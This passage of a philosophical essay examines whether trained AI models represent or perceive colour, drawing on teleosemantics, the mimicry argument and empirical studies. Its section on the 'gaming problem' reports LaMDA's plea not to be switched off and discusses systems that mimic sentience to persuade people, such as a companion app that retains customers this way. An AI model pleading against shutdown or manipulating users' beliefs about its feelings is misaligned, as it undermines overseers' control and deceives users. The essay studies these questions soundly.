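In these theories, functions can come from processes other than evolution. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three processes that Shea thinks can provide them: natural selection, contributing to a system's own survival, and learning from feedback. On this account, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. Gradient descent appears to be a form of learning from feedback. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares it to artificial selection and treats the role that a set of weights plays in reducing error as the function of those weights.

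The same paper points out that natural selection relies on random mutations, with organisms that have the more useful ones leaving more offspring. Gradient descent instead changes a single network, always in a direction calculated to reduce error, so the network doesn't have to compete with others. This difference is a good reason not to call gradient descent natural selection, but a weaker reason to deny that it confers functions. A child who adjusts her aim after each throw isn't choosing among random variants either, and we can still say that she throws as she does because it worked.

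Each step depends on the detector's actual activity as well as on what a slightly different weight would have done. The red detector was inactive for the two unripe tomatoes in the table, and its weight did not change. This answers a further objection, that each step depends only on what a different weight would have done and not on anything the detector achieved.

Another objection is that people choose the target, so any function belongs to them. In a comment under a Brains Blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a network differs from a PID controller, a device that might keep an oven at a set temperature by repeatedly correcting any departure from it. Engineers also tune the controller's settings to produce successful behaviour. A functional-history theorist could reply that engineers chose the controller's parts, whereas nobody had to choose the network's red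 detector, because training can produce one. Or she could accept that both have functions but say that perception requires more, such as constancy. Human purposes also seem unlikely to cancel a function. People bred bloodhounds to follow scents, but the dogs' fine discriminations of smell are still their own. The comparison is limited, though, because the dogs' ancestors could already smell.

A further difficulty is explaining when representation begins. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system that already uses its states in an organised way, but not how such a system arises. A network typically starts with random weights, and its later layers make no organised use of its detectors. After thousands of small training steps they do, but the theory does not identify the step at which the network first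 represented anything. The same difficulty arises for evolution, so it is no special reason to exclude machines.

Training does not give a function to everything it leaves in a network. A detector may survive from the random starting weights, or be a side effect of another that improved performance. If a researcher can read colour from a network's activity, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner describe a test for use in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from language models' activity, which made the models worse at matching verbs to subjects. A similar experiment could show that a network now uses colour information, but researchers would also need to examine earlier stages of training to show that the state persisted because of that use.

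### Labels and captions

If training can confer functions, it matters which ones. An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, so its detectors persist because they helped it match the labels. If the people labelling tomatoes only looked at photographs and wrote "ripe" for the red ones, the training error would depend on how well the classifier picked out red-looking tomatoes, whether or not they were ripe. If the labellers had cut open every tomato to check, the error would have depended on how well it picked out ripe ones.

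That still would not settle the content if all the ripe tomatoes in the training set were red and all the unripe ones green. Detecting redness would have reduced the error as much as detecting ripeness, just as flies and small dark moving things went together for the toad's ancestors. Adding ripe green tomatoes and unripe red ones would separate the two properties. It may be easier to work out the function of a network's detector than of a toad's, because engineers can keep every training image, while nobody has a complete record of what toads' ancestors ate.

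A vision encoder trained to match captions has a different target. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, such a model receives images and captions and learns to predict which belong together. If the caption is "a red car at dusk", a detector that helps to identify the car as red despite the dim light will reduce the error. This is a reason to think the detector's function is to indicate the colour of surfaces. But people rarely mention that grass is green, and they mention things that the light does not reveal, such as the name of the town. A detector for a photographer's watermark would also persist if it helped to predict captions. The colour detector's function might therefore be to indicate colours in the scene, or only what a person would write about the picture.

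More sensory data does not automatically solve this problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on recordings of people's sensory signals and movements. It would have far more information about the world than a text-only model, but it would learn from people's interactions with things rather than its own. They argue that its states could still fail to refer to those things. In their blog post, they say a model that accepts pixels needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels.

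### Colour, colour words or the next word

The first stage of training rewards a text-only model for predicting the next word. Suppose the model receives "The ripe tomato was bright" and the text continues with "red". The error depends on the probability the model gave to "red", and a tomato can affect that error only through text. A state that helped the model predict "red" might have the function of tracking the colour red, the use of the word "red", or just which word comes next.

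*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. On the first condition, they argue that patterns in the training text carry information about tomatoes indirectly, because the people who wrote the text had seen tomatoes. Most people have learned about enriched uranium in the same way, without encountering any, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

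The second condition is harder to meet. In the 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next word the model's proximate function, and accept that its standard of success concerns only language. They look for an ultimate function, a broader task that the model carries out by predicting words. Their main candidate comes from a later stage of training, when people rank the model's answers, partly by whether the answers are true. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. If states persist because they helped produce true answers about colour, they have a function that concerns colour, and they fail to perform it when the answer is false.

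They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text might sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position of the pieces, because the next legal move depends on the position. Researchers have found such states and shown that they affect the model's output. But a board game has fixed rules, so the list of moves determines the position exactly, whereas an ordinary sentence about a tomato doesn't specify the tomato's shade or the amount of light. The comparison therefore gives only modest support to the claim about colour.

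*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that before the later training, the states of language models represent how often words occur together, and that the later training redirects them towards human beliefs. Tracking human beliefs differs from tracking facts when the people ranking the answers are wrong. For example, many people believe that the colour red enrages bulls, although bulls respond to the movement of the cape. Suppose everyone ranking the answers shares this belief, and the model learns to output it. The model has made an error if the function of its states is to track facts about bulls, but it has succeeded if their function is to track what people believe.

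The training signal favours the second description in this example, since the false answer earned the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the developers told people to reward truth, and that a system can have a function it often fails to perform, like the animal that flees from harmless noises. But the animal's alarm persisted because real predators sometimes set it off. Similarly, the reply works only if true answers about this kind of subject sometimes earned a reward because they were true. That is plausible where people check the answers against the facts, and less plausible where they rank answers by what sounds right.

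Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model's history connects it to the world only indirectly, through the people who rate its answers. He argues that teleosemantics became credible through its application to animals that evolved to feed and flee, where the food or predator itself helped determine whether they survived. People can think about uranium despite having only indirect connections to it, so this objection alone may not show that a language model cannot represent colour. It does show how much such a model differs from the toad, in which the selected mechanism links a present fly to a present state through the eyes.

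That link matters more for perception than for representation in general. Even if a text-only model has states whose function is to track red, red things don't produce those states through a sensor. Such states would be more like thoughts about uranium than like seeing a tomato. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models perceive, and they say that having states with content does not imply having a mind or being conscious.

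Proponents of the functional-history view regard recent robots controlled by vision-language-action models as more interesting cases, because training can link what the cameras receive to what the robot does and whether it succeeds. If the robot learns to copy the movements of a person controlling it remotely, the error depends on how closely its commands match that person's. If it practises and receives a reward for lifting a cup, the error depends partly on the cup. In the second case, a state that helps the robot locate the cup persists because it has helped do that, and the cup now in front of the camera can produce that state. Of the systems considered here, a robot trained this way comes closest to meeting the functional-history standard.

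### Properties never met before

Suppose chemists make a dye in a shade that nothing has ever had. People can see the shade straight away, although no ancestor ever encountered it and they have never learned about it. If a state represents only what it was selected to respond to, it is hard to explain how a person's state could represent this shade.

Neander explains how a state can represent a new shade by appealing to second-order similarity, which is a match between two patterns of similarity. If the new shade lies between two familiar shades, and the state it causes lies between the states those shades cause, then the state represents the new shade by its position. This resembles the quality-space view, except that selection has already tied the familiar states to their colours. Another solution identifies functions with dispositions that contributed to evolutionary success. The visual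 system survived because it was disposed to produce different states for different mixtures of light, and its response to the new shade comes from the same disposition.

This problem arises constantly for trained networks, since almost every image they receive in use is new. Suppose the tomato sorter's red detector responds in proportion to the amount of red light, and that the amounts in training ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. A tomato that reflects 0.95 activates the detector a little more strongly than any earlier tomato did. On the dispositional solution, the new state can represent the new amount of red because the detector's disposition to respond in proportion to red light is the same one that reduced errors in training.

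The solution works less well far from the training range. Many rules give the same responses between 0.1 and 0.9 but different ones at 5, and training would have rewarded them all equally. An engineer can inspect the weights to see which rule the network follows. But if the detector doesn't respond at 5, we may not be able to tell from the training history alone whether it has failed to detect a very red tomato or never had the function of detecting such tomatoes.

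### Functions without a history

The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg also explains perception in terms of functions, but she rejects the appeal to history. In *Perceptual Capacities*, she holds that to perceive is to employ capacities whose function is to discriminate and single out particulars, which are individual objects, events or instances of a property, such as the redness of this tomato. She separates the function something has from how it came to have it. Hearts got the function of pumping blood through selection, but they could have had that function even with a different origin. On her view, Swampman therefore has all of Davidson's perceptual capacities from the start. She also allows that a computer can have a natural function, though not a biological one.

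Singling something out requires more than telling it apart from other things. *Accuracy Conditions, Functions, Perceptual Discrimination* (Schellenberg, 2019) gives the example of Raul, who has in front of him a surface with one red part and one blue part. To tell the parts apart, he can use either his capacity for red or his capacity for blue. He singles out the red part if he uses his capacity for red, and the blue part if he uses his capacity for blue, so his perceptual states differ even though he discriminates between the same two colours either way.

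Someone can also employ a capacity unsuccessfully. If Raul employs his capacity for red where nothing is red, as he might in a hallucination, he fails to single anything out and his state is inaccurate in that respect. If a vision-language model has such capacities, one might describe it the same way when it reports on an image it was never given. Schellenberg denies that capacities are just dispositions. Water triggers salt's disposition to dissolve, whereas a perceiver can employ a capacity more or less deliberately.

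This avoids the odd result about Swampman, but it leaves fewer facts to settle what a capacity is for. Suppose a red lamp leads the tomato sorter to push an unripe tomato into the ripe crate. The sorter may have failed to single out a ripe tomato, or it may have succeeded in singling out a source of red light. A functional-history theorist can look at which outcomes training rewarded to decide between these. Schellenberg holds that functions do not depend on anyone's interpretation, but she identifies each capacity by what it functions to single out, so we need to know the function before we can say which capacity the sorter has.

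On her account, someone has the capacity to single out red things if they would be able to do so when suitably related to those things, which includes having good light and the right sense organs. Read literally, this condition might apply to a text-only model that could single out red things if someone gave it a camera. But the language model GLM-5.2 could use images only after researchers had trained a layer to connect it to a vision encoder. Because this took training, adding the encoder was unlike turning on a light for someone who can already see, and it is more natural to say that the combined system gained a capacity that the language model alone had lacked.

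## The mimicry view: whether trained behaviour is evidence of perception

On the functional-history view, a system's past helps to determine what its states represent, while on the mimicry view, the past matters because it affects how much we can learn from what the system does now. If people trained a system to respond as humans do, that training may be enough to explain its human-like responses, without assuming that it has human-like perception.

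The most developed version of this argument is about consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, compare an alien who steps out of a spaceship and greets you with a social robot, designed to imitate people, that rolls off a factory floor and does the same. They argue that it is reasonable to assume the alien is conscious but not that the robot is, even if the two behave with equal sophistication.

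They argue that the alien is conscious from the Copernican principle in cosmology, that we should not assume we occupy a special place in the universe. They call an entity behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, all defined without assuming that it has a mind. They suppose that such entities have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If humans were the only conscious ones, or among very few, we would be inexplicably lucky. They conclude that we should assume by default that a behaviourally sophisticated entity is conscious, unless we have a specific reason for doubt, such as its being a mimic.

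### How the mimicry argument works

Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators avoid anything with their wing pattern. In the standard account, viceroy butterflies evolved similar wings because the resemblance kept predators away. Schwitzgebel and Pober find the same structure in all mimicry. The model (the monarch) has an observable feature, S1 (its wing pattern), that normally indicates some further feature, F (toxicity). The mimic (the viceroy) has a similar observable feature, S2. The receiver (the predator) treats S1 as a sign of F, and its reaction explains why S2 resembles S1.

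A toy that plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on is mimicking too. When a person says "hello", it normally indicates an intention to greet someone. The toy has no such intention and plays the word because its designers expected children to hear it as a greeting. This is mimicry even if the child isn't fooled, but mimicry does require a receiver. Someone who copies another person's route across stepping stones to keep her own feet dry is imitating, not mimicking, because nobody's reaction explains what she does.

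The argument itself has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a mimic has S2, that is not normally enough to infer that it has F.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics. They have features that suggest consciousness, and the best explanation is that these were modelled on another system's features for receivers who treat them as signs of consciousness.
3. For these systems, we therefore cannot infer consciousness from features that normally indicate it in humans.

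The first premise is hard to dispute, given how Schwitzgebel and Pober define mimicry. If the predators' reactions explain the viceroy's wings, we do not need toxicity to explain them. The second premise is easier to challenge. Schwitzgebel and Pober defend it by pointing to the first stage of a language model's training, which rewards the model only for matching human text. A model outputs that Sacramento is the capital of California because people have written that it is. If people had written something else, the output would have been different, even if Sacramento were still the capital.

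They accept that later training complicates this, because it can also reward correct answers and successful actions, but they still think the first stage mainly explains why the output resembles ours. They say that if developers could train a system primarily through direct engagement with the world, the argument would not apply to it. A single system could therefore be a mimic in some of its behaviour and not in the rest, depending on which part of its training explains each behaviour.

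The argument allows that a viceroy might be toxic and that a consciousness mimic might be conscious. But anyone who believes that a mimic has the underlying feature F needs direct evidence of F, or an argument that the mimic could not have the outward feature S2 without it. Schwitzgebel and Pober take no side on whether Swampman has a mind. They claim only that an entity's history affects what we are justified in believing about it.

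### The gaming problem

*Testing for Sentience in AI* (Birch, 2024) describes the 2022 headlines about a Google engineer who thought the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings. LaMDA had produced a plea not to be switched off, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discussed in an essay for the magazine Aeon (excerpted by York University's news site, YFile, 2023). When people report hopes and fears, their reports are real evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel. But LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including discussions of what would convince someone that an AI was sentient.

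Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. Gaming occurs when a non-sentient system uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people of its sentience. The system does not have to intend to deceive anyone. Even a system that does have the goal of persuading us need not be sentient, because, as they argue in a passage that LSE (2023) quotes, doing so could serve many other objectives. A companion app, for example, might keep its customers longer if they believed it cared about them.

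Birch later explained the problem by comparing language models with animals. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he says that if a mouse's behaviour suggests sentience, the best explanation is that the mouse is sentient. Researchers studying a language model, unlike those studying a mouse, have to worry that it has learned what humans find persuasive and is using that knowledge on them. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a response to a later manifesto of his, discusses the proposal to look for deeper features of a system's architecture that the system could not game, and agrees that tests should include them. It also points out that chatbots could still be conscious even if people attribute consciousness to them for bad reasons.

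By definition, only a non-sentient system can be gaming, so we cannot show that a system is gaming unless we already know that it is not sentient. But Andrews and Birch do not need to show that a system is gaming, because their problem arises whenever a non-sentient system with the same training would probably have behaved the same way.

### What carries over to perception

Schwitzgebel and Pober write about consciousness, and Andrews and Birch about sentience, but a perceptual state may involve neither. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) classes the low-level visual processes that extract an object's shape from light as mental but not conscious. To apply the argument to perception, we have to let F be perceiving something and check whether mimicry would still explain the behaviour.

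The mimicry view explains verbal reports well. If a text-only model outputs that a sunset looks orange, we can explain this by the many descriptions that sighted people have written, whereas the same report from a person would normally indicate that she had seen the colour. Such descriptions can also explain the orderly similarity judgements that models learn from text. Adding a camera does not make much difference to verbal reports, because a vision-language model that describes a painting's colours as vivid and moving may be repeating what people usually write about such paintings.

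Mimicry is a much less complete explanation when a system could not do the task without the present stimulus. Suppose a researcher picks a red or a green card at random, holds it up to a camera and asks the system which colour it is. The system gets twenty in a row right, which would happen by guessing about once in a million attempts. Human text may explain why the system has the words "red" and "green", and even why it applies them to these colours. But it doesn't explain why the system outputs "red" this time, which depends on the card. With the same training text, the output would have changed if the researcher had picked the other card.

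Alex the parrot learned to speak using the capacities that parrots use for mimicry, but Schwitzgebel and Pober count his saying "four corner paper" in front of a square piece of paper as a true signal. They also deny that a child who repeats the word "blicket" when shown a blicket is mainly engaged in mimicry, because her understanding of what the word refers to explains why she says it. We can't assume that a machine has such understanding, but Alex and the child show that a speaker can learn a word by copying and then use it because of what is in front of them.

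The cards rule out an answer based on text alone, but a simple colour sensor that plays one of two recordings would pass the same test, so passing it does not require more than sensing. The mimicry argument also does not apply to many machines that do sense things. The tomato sorter is not a mimic, because its pushes are not modelled on anyone's behaviour for the benefit of an audience. Any doubts about whether it perceives must rest on other grounds, such as its lack of constancy.

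### Putting numbers on the evidence

The value of a piece of behaviour as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the system perceived, compared with how likely it would be if the system did not. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(B | perceiver) / P(B | non-perceiver)

B is the behaviour, and P(B | perceiver) is the probability that a perceiver would show it. Suppose we start out thinking that there is a 10 per cent chance that the system perceives, which is odds of 1 to 9. The other numbers in this table are also invented for illustration, and each row starts from the same 10 per cent:

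| What the system would be if it did not perceive | P(B \| perceiver) | P(B \| non-perceiver) | Ratio | Odds after the test | Probability of perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine with no human examples to learn from | 80% | 10% | 8 | 8 to 9 | About 47% |
| A mimic | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A mimic given a new kind of stimulus | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |

In the first row, the behaviour is strong evidence of perception, but the probability stays just under a half because it started low. In the second, a mimic would show the behaviour as often as a perceiver, so observing it is evidence neither for nor against perception, and the probability stays at 10 per cent. In the third, the researcher has chosen a stimulus that human examples do not help with much. Perceivers do somewhat worse on it, but mimics do much worse, so the probability rises to 25 per cent.

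We may not know whether the system is a mimic. If we think a non-perceiver is equally likely to be a mimic or the kind of machine in the first row, its chance of showing the behaviour is the average of 80 and 10 per cent, which is 45 per cent. The ratio is then about 1.8, and the probability of perception rises to about 16 per cent.

Several tests can together make a strong case. If the system passes two tests like the one in the third row, the ratios multiply to 9 and the probability reaches 50 per cent. This assumes the tests are independent. If a mimic could use the same shortcut in both, the second pass would provide much less evidence than the first.

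### Does the charge prove too much?

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro thinks that accusations of mimicry often become impossible to refute. The pattern he describes in *The Mimicry Trap* starts with someone who is already committed to the view that a certain kind of entity lacks an ability. When the entity does things that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, she redescribes them as imitation, in such a way that nothing the entity did could change her mind.

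One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published a book of poems in 1773. Boston printers had refused to believe that she wrote them, so eighteen prominent men examined her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Another example is crows' use of tools, which sceptics attributed first to instinct and then, as evidence accumulated, to conditioning. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing patterns of reasoning, not the moral seriousness of the cases.

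Gilestro argues that blanket versions of the mimicry charge would also disqualify humans. If predicting words meant a model could not reason, then passing electrical signals would mean a brain could not reason either. If learning from examples discredited an ability, it would discredit the skill of a mathematician who had studied similar problems. Gilestro adds in an earlier version of the paper that nobody dismisses an expert's knowledge because it came from books. He challenges sceptics to name in advance a test that would change their minds, and to accept the same test for humans and animals.

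Gilestro discusses intelligence and sets consciousness aside, but his challenge is fair to put to sceptics about machine perception. Schwitzgebel and Pober can largely meet it, because they do not rule out any ability in advance and they say which kinds of training or further argument would restore the inference from behaviour. But they doubt that any argument for AI consciousness would currently win general agreement, so a sceptic could use their position to put off the question indefinitely.

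A test for perception, such as the one with the grey and white cards, is easier to name. Gilestro's criticism would apply to anyone who accepted success on this test as evidence of perception in an animal but dismissed it in a machine simply because the machine had learned from people.

He also imagines the same language model arriving as a black box on an alien probe. He suggests that many readers would then be more willing to credit it with intelligence, although only its known history has changed. He accepts that a system's history is real evidence, and asks how much it should count once other evidence accumulates. But if a black box from another star produced fluent English, the obvious explanation would be that someone had trained it on human writing, and the mimicry argument would then apply to it as well.

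### The behavioural inference principle

Cognitive scientists already infer hidden states from behaviour. Palminteri and Wu, in *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, want to extend this method to machines. Their behavioural inference principle is that we should attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour. They reject the common requirement that the system must perform the computations that some theory identifies with consciousness. We attribute consciousness to one another without knowing which computations our brains perform, so they think it would be a double standard to apply this requirement to machines. They still conclude that current language models are probably not conscious in the richer sense.

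They also state the principle more generally: if an agent displays behaviour B, it probably has cognitive process C. In this form it covers perception too. They express the inference as

P(Z | X) ∝ P(X | Z) P(Z)

where Z is the hidden property, X is the behaviour and ∝ means "is proportional to". On their account, the difference between animals and machines lies in P(Z), the prior probability. We start out more doubtful about machines, so we need more behavioural evidence to change our minds.

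Mimicry creates a problem that a lower prior does not capture. The formula leaves out the probability that a system without Z would produce X. If this is lower than P(X | Z), enough independent evidence will overcome even a very low prior. If the two are equal, as in the second row of the table, no amount of the same evidence will make Z more probable. Their principle can accommodate this, because attributing perception to a system explains little if a system without perception would have behaved the same way. But then the same behaviour counts as evidence under the principle as under the mimicry argument.

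In a related objection, Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored answer for every possible conversation, which would seem intelligent without being so. Palminteri and Wu reply that science deals with what is physically possible, and that nobody could build such a machine or wait for it to find its answers. Gilestro makes a similar point about actual models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up several terabytes, so it cannot have stored all the text, although it may have memorised parts. This is a good reply to the claim that language models only look up answers, but it does not answer Schwitzgebel and Pober, who define mimicry by why a resemblance exists, not by whether the mimic looks up stored answers.

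Palminteri and Wu also allow evidence from inside a system. They imagine Spartans who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. A visiting scientist would reasonably conclude that they feel none, but would revise that conclusion if she later detected signs of pain in their brains. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a model's answers are uninformative can examine how the model produces them.

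### Perceiving in order to imitate

Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a good way to imitate a perceiver's responses may be to perceive. They imagine a butterfly whose easiest way to produce the monarch's wing pattern is to make a chemical that is toxic to predators. That butterfly would be toxic because it was a mimic. Likewise, the obvious way to behave over a long period as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A receiver good enough at detecting fakes would be convinced only by a mimic that had really acquired the feature it appeared to have.

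Suppose developers train a model to give the answers that people give about the grey and white cards. If the training set includes thousands of surfaces, lights and backgrounds, memorising each case becomes impractical, and the most efficient way to match people's answers may be to estimate how much of the light each surface reflects. The model would then have acquired a form of constancy by learning to imitate.

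This reply works better for perception than for consciousness. We can work out what information a system needs to give the right answers about the cards, and then look for that information in its activity. But nobody has established which answers a system could give only if it had experiences.

The reply depends on how demanding the imitation was. If most of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow, a model can match people's answers about a banana's colour without using the colour in the picture. GLM-5.2 likewise answered many exam questions correctly without their images. Training that rewards such answers is less likely to produce anything like perception, and a test that accepts them can't show whether it has.

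### Can people tell the difference?

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues measured how well AI systems pass for human. They collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models in a study led from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges carried out 72,191 tests. In a typical test, a judge received one stimulus and one answer and decided whether the answer came from a human or a machine. Half the answers came from humans and half from machines.

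Three of the six tasks concerned language: captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation. The other three concerned vision:

- **Colour estimation:** name the dominant colour of an image.
- **Object detection:** say in three single words what is in an image.
- **Attention prediction:** produce a sequence of eye movements over an image. The human sequences came from eye-tracking while people looked freely or searched for an object.

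The human judges did only a little better than chance at all three:

| Task | Human answers correctly identified | Machine answers correctly identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour estimation | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Object detection | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Attention prediction | 63% | 50% | 56.5% |

Some models did better than these averages suggest. Judges took the object detector Detectron for a human 49 per cent of the time, and the eye-movement model IVSN 57 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o for all six tasks, the average of the two kinds of correct identification stayed between 44 and 56 per cent.

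A result near 50 per cent means that the judges could not tell human answers from machine answers, which depends on the judges as well as the machines. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do the same job. In object detection, these correctly identified 90 per cent of the human answers and 72 per cent of the machine answers. For eye movements, the figures were 79 and 80 per cent. The classifiers had picked up systematic differences that people had missed. The human judges did better than the classifiers only in colour estimation.

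The eye-movement results are particularly weak evidence about perception. As a check, Zhang and colleagues laid one pattern of eye movements over different images. Judges were right only 50 per cent of the time on these trials, although they spotted 82 per cent of grossly abnormal patterns, such as a gaze fixed on one random point. If people can't tell whether a gaze pattern belongs with an image, a machine can pass for human even when its output doesn't depend on the image.

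In the colour task, judges could compare the answer with the image, so they would often have caught a machine that ignored the image. Passing is therefore some evidence that the machine used the image, but little evidence of how, because many different processes could produce a single word such as "blue". A simple baseline that worked from an image's mean colour content fooled judges 34 per cent of the time.

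Failing to pass for human also doesn't count much against perception. Dogs perceive, but a dog would be easy to tell from a person by what it picks out in a scene. The same might be true of a person with unusual colour vision. Zhang and colleagues similarly separate imitation from accuracy. If a dog is so well hidden that people take it for a wolf, a machine that makes the same mistake is a better imitator than one that correctly identifies the dog.

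Judges may do much better when they can choose what to ask. In the conversation task, judges who read finished conversations correctly identified the speakers about 57 per cent of the time. When judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5, they were right every time. Some of the clues had nothing to do with the model's abilities, such as its typing speed or its statements that it was an AI. Judges also made some mistakes when they questioned a Llama model with its safeguards disabled. In a vision task, judges could choose each image based on the model's last answer. A judge who suspected that a model had called a banana yellow because bananas usually are could show it a blue one.

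## Sensory similarity judgements by models trained only on text

A language model trained only on text can output that orange is closer to red than to blue. A single sentence in its training text might explain that answer, but researchers have found that language models can also reproduce whole patterns of human similarity judgements for colours, sounds and tastes. On the quality-space view, such a pattern makes a sensory state the state it is. This raises the question of whether a system can have the right pattern without ever having sensed anything.

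### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They compared the models' internal activity for colour words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

The words' positions on the map came from a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named each of 330 colour chips. The position of "orange", for example, was the average position of the chips that people called orange. A model's activity for a word was its average activity for that word across simple sentences, such as "the skirt is orange".

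They then asked whether the model and the map agreed about which colours are alike. For example, they agree about red, orange and blue if both put red closer to orange than to blue. Kendall's τ summarises many such comparisons:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

For the 18 most common colour words, BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences, so it agreed with the map about 62 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. In a second test, the researchers fitted a formula to predict each chip's place on the map from the model's activity. At best, BERT's activity explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than when they shuffled the colours.

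Much simpler methods did almost as well. A count of which words appear next to each colour word scored 72 points on the second test. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also scored 72, and its τ was 0.23. Patterns in which words occur together therefore already contain much of the structure of colour.

### Six kinds of sensory judgement

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked language models for similarity ratings directly. An early version, *What Language Reveals about Perception* (2023), used GPT-3. The later one added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt described the task, gave three pairs of stimuli with the ratings people had given them, and ended with a new pair for the model to rate. For colours, the new pair might be the codes #FF0000 and #A020F0, with a scale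 from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with human data. These were the strongest results in the main experiment:

| Quality | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

When the researchers split the human participants into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.63 for consonants, compared with 0.95 for pitch. The low figure for consonants is therefore weaker evidence that the models failed.

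When colours were placed so that those GPT-4 rated as similar lay close together, they formed the familiar colour wheel. GPT-3's pitch ratings produced a spiral in which each turn was an octave, a doubling of frequency. People also hear notes an octave apart as especially similar.

The pitch spiral came from a text-only model, but the colour wheel came from GPT-4, the only model trained on images. The text-only models' colour ratings still correlated with people's at above 0.6. GPT-4's advantage over the average of the text-only models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16), which suggests that training on images was not the main reason for it.

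The models might have memorised some of the answers, since four of the human datasets came from published studies, but the pitch and consonant data were new. Marjieh and colleagues also shifted each tone by a tenth of a semitone so that its frequency no longer matched any standard note. The correlations for pitch stayed at 0.86 or above.

A different worry is that a model given colour codes could compare the colours correctly by arithmetic. A code such as #FFA500 gives the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen should produce, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Red is (255, 0, 0), orange is (255, 165, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255). If these are treated as positions in space, orange is 165 units from red and √(255² + 165² + 255²) ≈ 397 from blue.

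To check this, the researchers replaced the codes with colour names, and GPT-4's correlation with people's judgements fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.79. The correlation was 0.53 with lists of words that people associated with each colour, and 0.77 with pictures of the colours. The picture prompts included no example ratings, so the lower figure for pictures does not show that GPT-4 compares colours better from text than from images.

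A language model may learn to connect colour codes with words from web pages. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that web pages contain colour codes in their display instructions, close to ordinary prose about what is on the page. They asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated each of 71 colour codes with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.93 between two groups of people.

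GPT-4's colour naming depended on the form of the text it was given. Marjieh and colleagues found that, when prompted in Russian, it divided blues into a lighter and a darker category, as Russian speakers do, although the colour codes were the same as in the English prompts. It named the same colours less accurately when given CIELAB coordinates instead of those codes.

### How well the structure holds up inside the models

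*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) examined newer open models layer by layer, using short prompts that contained colour codes, frequencies or the names of tastes. In the middle layers, the representations of colours formed a circle and those of tones formed an arc. The overall arrangement of tastes resembled the human one, but the similarities between individual pairs matched human judgements less well. The structure weakened in later layers. Singh and Chopra warn that a match with human data is not evidence of human-like perception.

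Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used descriptions that people had written for colours, such as "dark green" and "shark skin". They scored how well a model's similarities matched CIELAB's, using a measure that is near 0 for unrelated patterns and high for matching ones. Across five text-only models and samples of 122 English descriptions, the models' best layers scored 0.20 to 0.26 and their last layers 0.08 to 0.17. Descriptions containing a basic colour word had best scores of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the rest.

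In three of the five models, the best layer was the first, where each token's representation is still the list of numbers learned for it in training and doesn't yet include information from neighbouring tokens. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages name colours rather than how colours look.

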